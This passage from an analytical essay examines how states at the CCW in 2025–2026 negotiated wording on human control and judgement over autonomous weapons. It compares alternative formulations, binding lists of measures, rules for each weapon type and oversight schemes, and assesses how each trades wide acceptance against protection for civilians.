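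The wording of the paragraphs helps explain the American change of tone. They present control as necessary to uphold humanitarian law, which makes it a means of obeying existing rules and not a separate duty. Before it joined the consensus, Türkiye put on record that the references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" and do not require constant direct control.

The talks therefore kept the word "control" despite the objections to it, but largely with a meaning that the objectors could accept. "Meaningful" disappeared early, and the text now expressly describes only judgement, not control, as human. The December 2025 text no longer includes supervision even as a measure, unless one counts the chain of command, which supervises soldiers more than weapons. The text still refers to intervention in two places. It defines an autonomous weapon by the absence of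 intervention, and it includes a limited form of intervention, the ability to deactivate the weapon. This is much less than the combination of limits, supervision and timely intervention that the Dutch advisers listed in 2021.

### The Review Conference

The Convention's Seventh Review Conference, held from 16 to 21 November 2026, agreed on a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028. It left the instrument's legal form open, so the result could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or something in between.

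Governments had set out their positions at the preparatory meeting in September. The United States wanted several more years of talks, with additional sessions and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It thought states should work out in more detail how existing law applies to these weapons and voluntarily exchange information about their practice. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. Türkiye had already said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

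By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the Convention's 128 members, according to Human Rights Watch. WILPF, the women's peace organisation that runs Reaching Critical Will, reports that support had grown from over 40 states to over 70 during the March session. Austria said that another mandate only to deliberate would not solve any of the outstanding issues. Switzerland also wanted a legally binding instrument, but was open to combining binding and political elements.

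The ICRC called the July draft a strong and sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027. It wanted the treaty to go further than the draft by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and restoring the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. Both proposals would limit what the weapons may target, regardless of how well people control them.

The conference's decision falls between these positions. Under "elaborate", the word that replaced "negotiate", delegations are supposed to produce an instrument and not just exchange views. But any member can still block the result.

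The mandate leaves the wording on the human role open. The expert group had asked the conference to endorse its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so delegations can reopen even the sentences they agreed on in September. Norway and Pakistan could try to restore "human" before "control", and Israel could try to make the measures expressly optional.

The wording is harder to finish because the text's legal form is still undecided. In September the chair dropped a paragraph because delegations could accept neither "shall" nor "should". They will face the same choice over the measures of control. A state that fields a weapon without a stop function would break the law if a treaty said that users must be able to deactivate it, but would only be ignoring a recommendation if a declaration said that they should be able to.

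## Can one concept be both widely acceptable and complete enough?

No wording that states have tried so far is both widely acceptable and complete enough. Major military powers objected to the most protective phrases. In September 2026 they accepted "control and human judgement", but each government can decide much of what that phrase means. A broad phrase could probably meet both requirements if a treaty added a binding list of minimum measures and separate limits on targets. States have drafted such measures but disagree about whether anyone has to follow them.

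### Why vague phrases attract signatures

Suppose three states are considering a treaty that requires "human control" over autonomous weapons. The first thinks this means a working radio link, the second a limit on the search area, and the third a legal review before purchase. All three can sign, but if each state decides for itself what the phrase means, the treaty guarantees civilians nothing, because the three readings have no requirement in common. The third state could review a munition and then let it search a whole province without a radio link. If the drafters wrote a maximum search area into the treaty, civilians would gain definite protection, but the third state might refuse to sign.

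A state can generally sign a treaty if at least one permitted reading suits it, but the treaty guarantees only what every permitted reading requires. Allowing another reading may therefore attract more states, but it cannot strengthen the guarantee.

In September 2026, before joining the consensus on the expert group's report, Türkiye said that "must" in the text reflected only the duties each state already had, according to a United Nations transcript. It accepted the text as a "technical reference" but denied that this showed the rules to be customary law. A week later, at a meeting recorded in another United Nations transcript, Russia repeated that states should choose their own forms and methods of control, and the chair acknowledged that the differences between states "have not disappeared". Austria warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". The subtitle of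 EJIL: Talk!'s legal commentary *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", would also describe the report's paragraph on control.

### Is the trade-off real?

The argument depends on each state interpreting the phrase for itself. If a court or other governments could impose a reading, a cautious state would worry about the one it liked least, and vagueness would deter it from accepting the phrase. Israel rejected "human judgement and control" partly for this reason. It admitted that the phrase had several possible readings, but thought the wording "strongly invites" the one that requires continuous control. The United States complained in 2025 that states read the compromise phrase in different ways. Vagueness therefore lost the phrase the support of two states that might have been expected to back it.

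Making a rule more precise does not always mean fewer states will sign it, because a precise rule can be lenient. A rule that every loitering munition must destroy itself within a year would be clear, but few governments would object because it would hardly restrict them. Governments mostly resist rules that would take away weapons they want to use.

Part of the trade-off is therefore avoidable. Some states may oppose a phrase because they think it demands more than its supporters intend, and Norway would have preferred to address this by agreeing on what "human judgement and control" means and does not mean. Clarifying a phrase would not remove the rest of the trade-off, because a government that wants to send a munition over a town for five hours without a link will reject any wording that clearly forbids it.

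### Five wordings and what they leave out

The table compares five wordings with four aims of meaningful human control: lawful attacks, accountability, human dignity and predictability. Each example satisfies the wording when it is read literally and by itself, but defeats the aim. The first row uses Article 36's account of meaningful human control.

| Wording | Lawful attacks | Accountability | Human dignity | Predictability |
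|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | A well-informed officer deliberately attacks a market | A software fault that no reasonable test would have found causes a wrong strike | A sentry gun shoots soldiers by their body heat while an informed officer supervises | No clear gap, because the technology must be predictable |
| Human supervision | A crew watches a school bus drive into the target area but cannot stop the munition | The operator who watched takes the blame for limits that others set | A sentry gun shoots soldiers while a guard watches | A swarm changes its tactics in flight while an operator follows it on a map |
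| Ability to intervene | An operator has two seconds to veto a strike and sees only a symbol | The operator takes the blame for not using that veto | A sentry gun shoots soldiers unless a guard stops it | A munition with a stop button learns new behaviour during its mission |
| Human judgement | An officer thinks carefully, then launches the five-hour munition of case B | A commander relies in good faith on wrong test data | One decision lets a weapon kill any soldier it finds in a valley for a week | An officer launches a weapon after honestly guessing what it will do |
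| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | A state decides that a timer is appropriate for case B | Twenty people share control, and each does their own task properly | A state decides that a sentry gun needs little control in a closed border zone | A state decides that a learning weapon is appropriate for a desert |

Some of these gaps are more serious than others. The attack on the market is already a war crime, and no description of the human role will stop an officer who intends it. Compensation is a better response to the hidden software fault than control. The gaps in supervision and intervention matter more, because a state could build ordinary weapons with these gaps and still comply. In the last row, an independent body that decided what is appropriate could close all four gaps, but a government that decides for itself can leave them all open.

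None of the five wordings protects dignity, because the sentry gun still uses sensor data to select people, even when a guard supervises it well. Banning weapons that target people would protect dignity better than any phrase about control.

The ICRC proposed such a ban in August 2026 for weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person. Its reasons were mostly practical. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also feared that armed groups would acquire or modify them and that police forces would adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

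### How acceptable is "control"?

Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Commonalities, CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, which Bonnie Docherty delivered in 2020, gives the best-known figure on acceptability. Docherty said that "at least three-quarters" of the states that had just presented written comments on the guiding principles had focused on human control as essential to complying with the law and moral standards.

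This is good evidence that the word was popular, but it does not show that three-quarters of states wanted the same thing. The figure is for "human control", without "meaningful", and includes governments that disagreed about whether control could end at activation. It apparently covers the states that commented or spoke, not all members of the Convention. Human Rights Watch also coordinated the campaign for a treaty, so it had an interest in finding common ground.

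Docherty also called control "a stronger and broader term" than judgement or intervention. It is stronger in that someone who can only judge may be unable to affect the weapon. Whether it is broader depends on the definition. Human Rights Watch sorted the components of meaningful human control into three groups: the information people need to make decisions, technical features such as reliability and the ability to intervene, and limits on where, when and against what the weapon operates. Control defined this way includes judgement and intervention, and Human Rights Watch said no component was enough by itself.

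The word "control" alone does not guarantee any of this. South Africa took it more narrowly to mean operating the weapon directly, while Britain took it to include non-human mechanisms, a broader reading that Human Rights Watch would not welcome.

A widely supported term can still fail in Geneva, because the Convention decides by consensus and any one of its 128 members can block it. Support from three-quarters of them, or 96 states, would be enough to start a treaty elsewhere.

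The campaign's more recent figures measure support for a treaty, not for a particular wording. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports that Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and estimates that about a dozen oppose one, including the United States, Israel and Russia. At the November conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported negotiating a treaty or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The 98 include states that were only open to negotiations, which commits a government to very little.

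Support for negotiating on the basis of the rolling text also grew while the text used the compromise phrase. Brazil spoke for 42 supporting countries in September 2025, and a year later there were more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This does not prove that the phrase caused the increase, but many supporters of meaningful human control could evidently accept a different term.

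The events of late 2026 suggest that wording is not the main obstacle. In September the United States and Russia accepted a non-binding report that called for control and human judgement, but in November they opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia considered existing law sufficient. Replacing "control" with "judgement" would not have met either objection. Both governments could accept "control" in a non-binding text, so the word's acceptability depends heavily on the text's legal form.

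### A broad phrase with a binding list

Drafters could combine a general phrase, to cover weapons that nobody foresaw, with a list of specific duties that sets a minimum for every weapon. The ICRC, which considers all the listed measures necessary, pointed out in the September debate that they contained no thresholds. States would have to limit the area and duration of a weapon's use, for example, but could choose the limits themselves. The ICRC added that armed forces already take such measures with existing weapons.

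But states then disagree over the list of measures. Israel wanted it to say that measures "can include, where appropriate" the listed items. It also wanted to replace the rule that only people may authorise changes to the mission with one allowing a system to change its own mission as long as the change did not violate humanitarian law. Israel's version would have added almost nothing to existing law. Pakistan wanted binding measures but would accept ambiguity: "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either." If governments can choose which measures on the list to apply, the phrase remains nearly as vague as before.

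But the Convention has produced a binding list before. In 1996 its members amended the protocol on landmines, which combines a general duty to take feasible precautions with exact technical limits. No more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work as a mine after 120 days. States that needed time could postpone compliance with these limits for up to nine years. The United States, Russia and China all joined the amended protocol.

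This precedent shows that major powers will sometimes accept numerical standards, especially if they can delay applying them. But many governments thought the protocol far too weak, and the following year they agreed a complete ban on anti-personnel mines outside the Convention. The three powers have not joined that ban. It is also much harder to measure how well an officer understands a weapon than to count mines that fail to explode.

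### Rules for each type of weapon and use

In their 2019 essay *Filling the Empty Box*, the Italian scholars Amoroso and Tamburrini agree that "constructive ambiguity" helped meaningful human control win support, but they also call the requirement "little more than an empty box". To fill it, they propose rules of the form "if the weapon and its use are like this, then people must do that".

The "if" part covers what the mission is, where the weapon operates, and how the weapon works. It distinguishes, for example, between defence and attack, between people and empty vehicles as targets, and between places with and without civilians. The "then" part assigns the human role, using a scale based on Noel Sharkey's, with no human involvement after activation at the lowest level. The top two levels, at which a person selects the target or chooses it from a list, apply unless states have agreed an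 exception.

| Weapon or use | What people must do |
|---|---|
| A system that only defends against incoming shells or rockets | Supervise it and be able to veto its choices |
| An attack on a target that people chose during planning | Confirm that nothing has changed, then approve the attack |
| A sentry gun in an area without civilians | Check whether the person is wounded or surrendering before approving an attack |
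| A weapon that loiters, learns or operates in a swarm | Normally select the target, or choose it from a list |
| Anything for which states have agreed no exception | Select the target, or choose it from a list |

Amoroso and Tamburrini hoped the exceptions would reassure governments that feared losing weapons such as Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets. They criticised the Dutch approach as too permissive, arguing that planning may provide enough control over an attack on a known target but works badly for targets that appear unexpectedly. They also argued that relying on planning leaves a state with a duty to protect civilians but no ability to do so once the weapon is in the air.

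Their rules would protect civilians better than any of the five wordings, but would be laborious for states to negotiate. There are 128 combinations of answers to just seven yes-or-no questions: whether the mission is defensive, whether people chose the target in advance, whether the target is a person, whether civilians are near, and whether the weapon loiters, learns or swarms. Some weapons would not fit the categories. The interceptor in iPRAW's example is defensive when it intercepts, but arguably not when it fires back.

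The default rule removes most of this work, because governments need to negotiate only the exceptions they want, but it also makes the scheme harder to accept. A state with a new weapon would need other governments' consent before using it with less human involvement, and in a consensus forum a rival could block it. More states would sign if the default were reversed, so that they could use any weapon until they agreed to restrict it, but the scheme would then protect fewer people.

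A modest version might work better, in which states could agree on rules for a few common uses, starting with ships' guns, and leave the rest to a general phrase. The Netherlands would then know that it could keep the Goalkeeper as long as sailors supervised it. The talks have not yet gone even this far. The paragraph on context that states debated in September 2026 listed the surroundings and the weapon's capabilities as factors to consider, but attached no particular human role to them.

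### Oversight before, during and after use

Control could also become part of a wider duty of oversight. Discussions of control tend to focus on one person and one weapon, while oversight also covers the institutions around them. Oversight has technical, human and institutional parts, and each applies before, during and after an attack. Something can go wrong in any of these nine areas, and someone should be responsible for each.

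For the radar-hunting munition, engineers would test its sensors beforehand, the army would train its officers, and parliament might limit where the army could use it. During the attack, the munition would record its sensor readings, an officer would monitor the available information, and headquarters would check that the unit stayed within its orders. Afterwards, technicians would examine the data, the officer would explain the decision to launch, and an independent investigator could question both.

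This approach is good at finding faults that a rule about the operator would miss. In the Patriot's case, it would have made someone responsible for telling the crews' instructors about the misclassifications found in tests. States may also accept it more easily, since Britain, Australia and Israel already regard design, planning and testing as ways to exercise control or judgement. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* supports a similar approach for drone swarms.

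But an investigation after the strike cannot save the family in case B. A government could also cite nine well-documented procedures even if nobody was able to limit the attack. And dividing control among many people may leave nobody liable, as the Dutch advisers acknowledged in 2021.

Supporters can partly answer this by defining accountability strictly. The Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. Under this definition, nobody is accountable merely because their name is on a form. Within a country, a parliament or a military court can serve as the forum. No international body could question a foreign commander about an autonomous weapon in the same way, so oversight would depend on each government's willingness to investigate its own forces.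 Such accountability seems useful in addition to control at the time of the attack, but a poor replacement for it.

### Dropping the term

In *Governing autonomous weapon systems*, a paper for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, Chavannes, Klonowska and Sweijs question whether meaningful human control should be the main or only basis for regulation. They surveyed other proposals and held a workshop in late 2019 with about twenty legal, military, political and technical experts. They concluded that states should clarify existing law, comply with it better, and turn it into technical standards that engineers can apply. Smaller states such as the Netherlands could form a "coalition of the willing", develop good standards at home and promote them abroad.

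This would avoid the consensus rule. If several countries refused to buy munitions that lacked a tested abort function, manufacturers would have a reason to include one, even if Russia objected in Geneva. However, the countries whose weapons cause the most concern build their own and could ignore the standard. Chavannes and colleagues blame the deadlock partly on different readings of the term and partly on major states' unwillingness to give up a possible military advantage. A new vocabulary can help only with the first. Technical standards also need a purpose, and "control" describes the purpose of an abort function fairly well.

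The *DILEMA Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military* (January 2023), from a research group at the Asser Institute, proposes "human agency" instead of meaningful human control. The statement, which Klonowska also co-wrote, credits meaningful human control with framing the early debate but finds it too simple. "Control" suggests that people act on machines, when machines also influence what people notice, expect and decide. "Human agency" covers people's perceptions, reasoning, goals and decisions.

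Their criticism applies to some real problems. Suppose software examines ten thousand phone records and recommends forty people as targets, and an officer approves each strike. The Geneva text would not apply because no autonomous weapon is involved. The officer seems to be in control, but the software has determined which forty people the officer considers. The DILEMA project wants regulation to cover such systems, and "agency" is a better word than "control" for what the officer may have lost.

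As a legal requirement, though, human agency would probably be even vaguer. The statement counts design and regulation among the ways people exercise agency before a weapon is used. A government could therefore say that its engineers had exercised agency over a munition that nobody could stop. The researchers could fairly reply that they offered a tool for analysis and wanted international law to supply the limits, but a treaty would then still need another term or a list of measures. *Meaningful Human Command*, from 2026, has the same problem if "command" replaces "control", because an officer can command an attack without being able to limit it.

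Dropping the older term would also have a political disadvantage, because campaigners and the ICRC have used it for years to explain to the public what they want.

### Can practice make a vague phrase precise?

Some vague legal terms have become clearer over time. For example, the word "feasible" in the duty to take feasible precautions gives a commander little guidance by itself, but states have defined it as what is practicable in the circumstances. For mines, the 1996 protocol lists which circumstances matter: the effect on civilians for as long as the minefield exists, protective measures such as fences and warnings, the available alternatives, and military needs.

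Independent bodies have also applied the standard to real attacks. In 2004 the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitral tribunal, examined an air raid in which Eritrean aircraft dropped cluster bombs near a school in the Ethiopian city of Mekele. It did not find that Eritrea had deliberately aimed at civilians, and thought wrong data in the aircraft's aiming computers might have been a cause. It still held Eritrea liable for failing to take all feasible precautions. A ruling like this gives air forces reason to check their targeting data, even though the treaty does not mention computers.

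Several things made this possible. The duty was binding, so a state could be liable for breaching it. It concerned particular acts, such as verifying a target or choosing a weapon, and a tribunal could ask what else the attacker might have done. Armed forces had legal advisers and manuals that turned the standard into routines. In this case, both governments had also agreed to let outsiders examine the evidence.

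Without such conditions, a term can stay vague for a long time. The Martens Clause of 1899 appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Chavannes and colleagues note that a government can read it as forbidding a great deal about autonomous weapons or almost nothing, depending on its interests. They add that too few states review weapons openly. A secret review may improve one weapon, but other governments cannot learn from it what the law requires.

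"Control and human judgement" currently has few of these advantages. The September report is not binding, so nobody can breach it. Its measures concern particular acts, such as limiting the area of an attack, which would help a future tribunal. But the evidence may be hard to obtain, because a loitering munition destroys itself when it strikes, and if it had no communications link, nobody may learn what its sensors detected.

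Engineers also cannot wait decades for courts to develop a standard. A pilot can decide during a mission whether another pass over the target is feasible, while someone programming a munition must set in advance the level of certainty required for a strike. Chavannes and colleagues similarly argue that the law's open-ended rules are hard to build into a weapon because they leave room for interpretation in each situation.

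A treaty could create some of the missing conditions by requiring states to keep records of attacks and share information about their reviews. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggested that a government should tell the others whenever it wanted to use a weapon with less human involvement than the default, and explain which exception applied. Türkiye has already resisted sharing some information, saying in its understanding of the September report that nothing in the report should require states to share proprietary technology, source code or training data.
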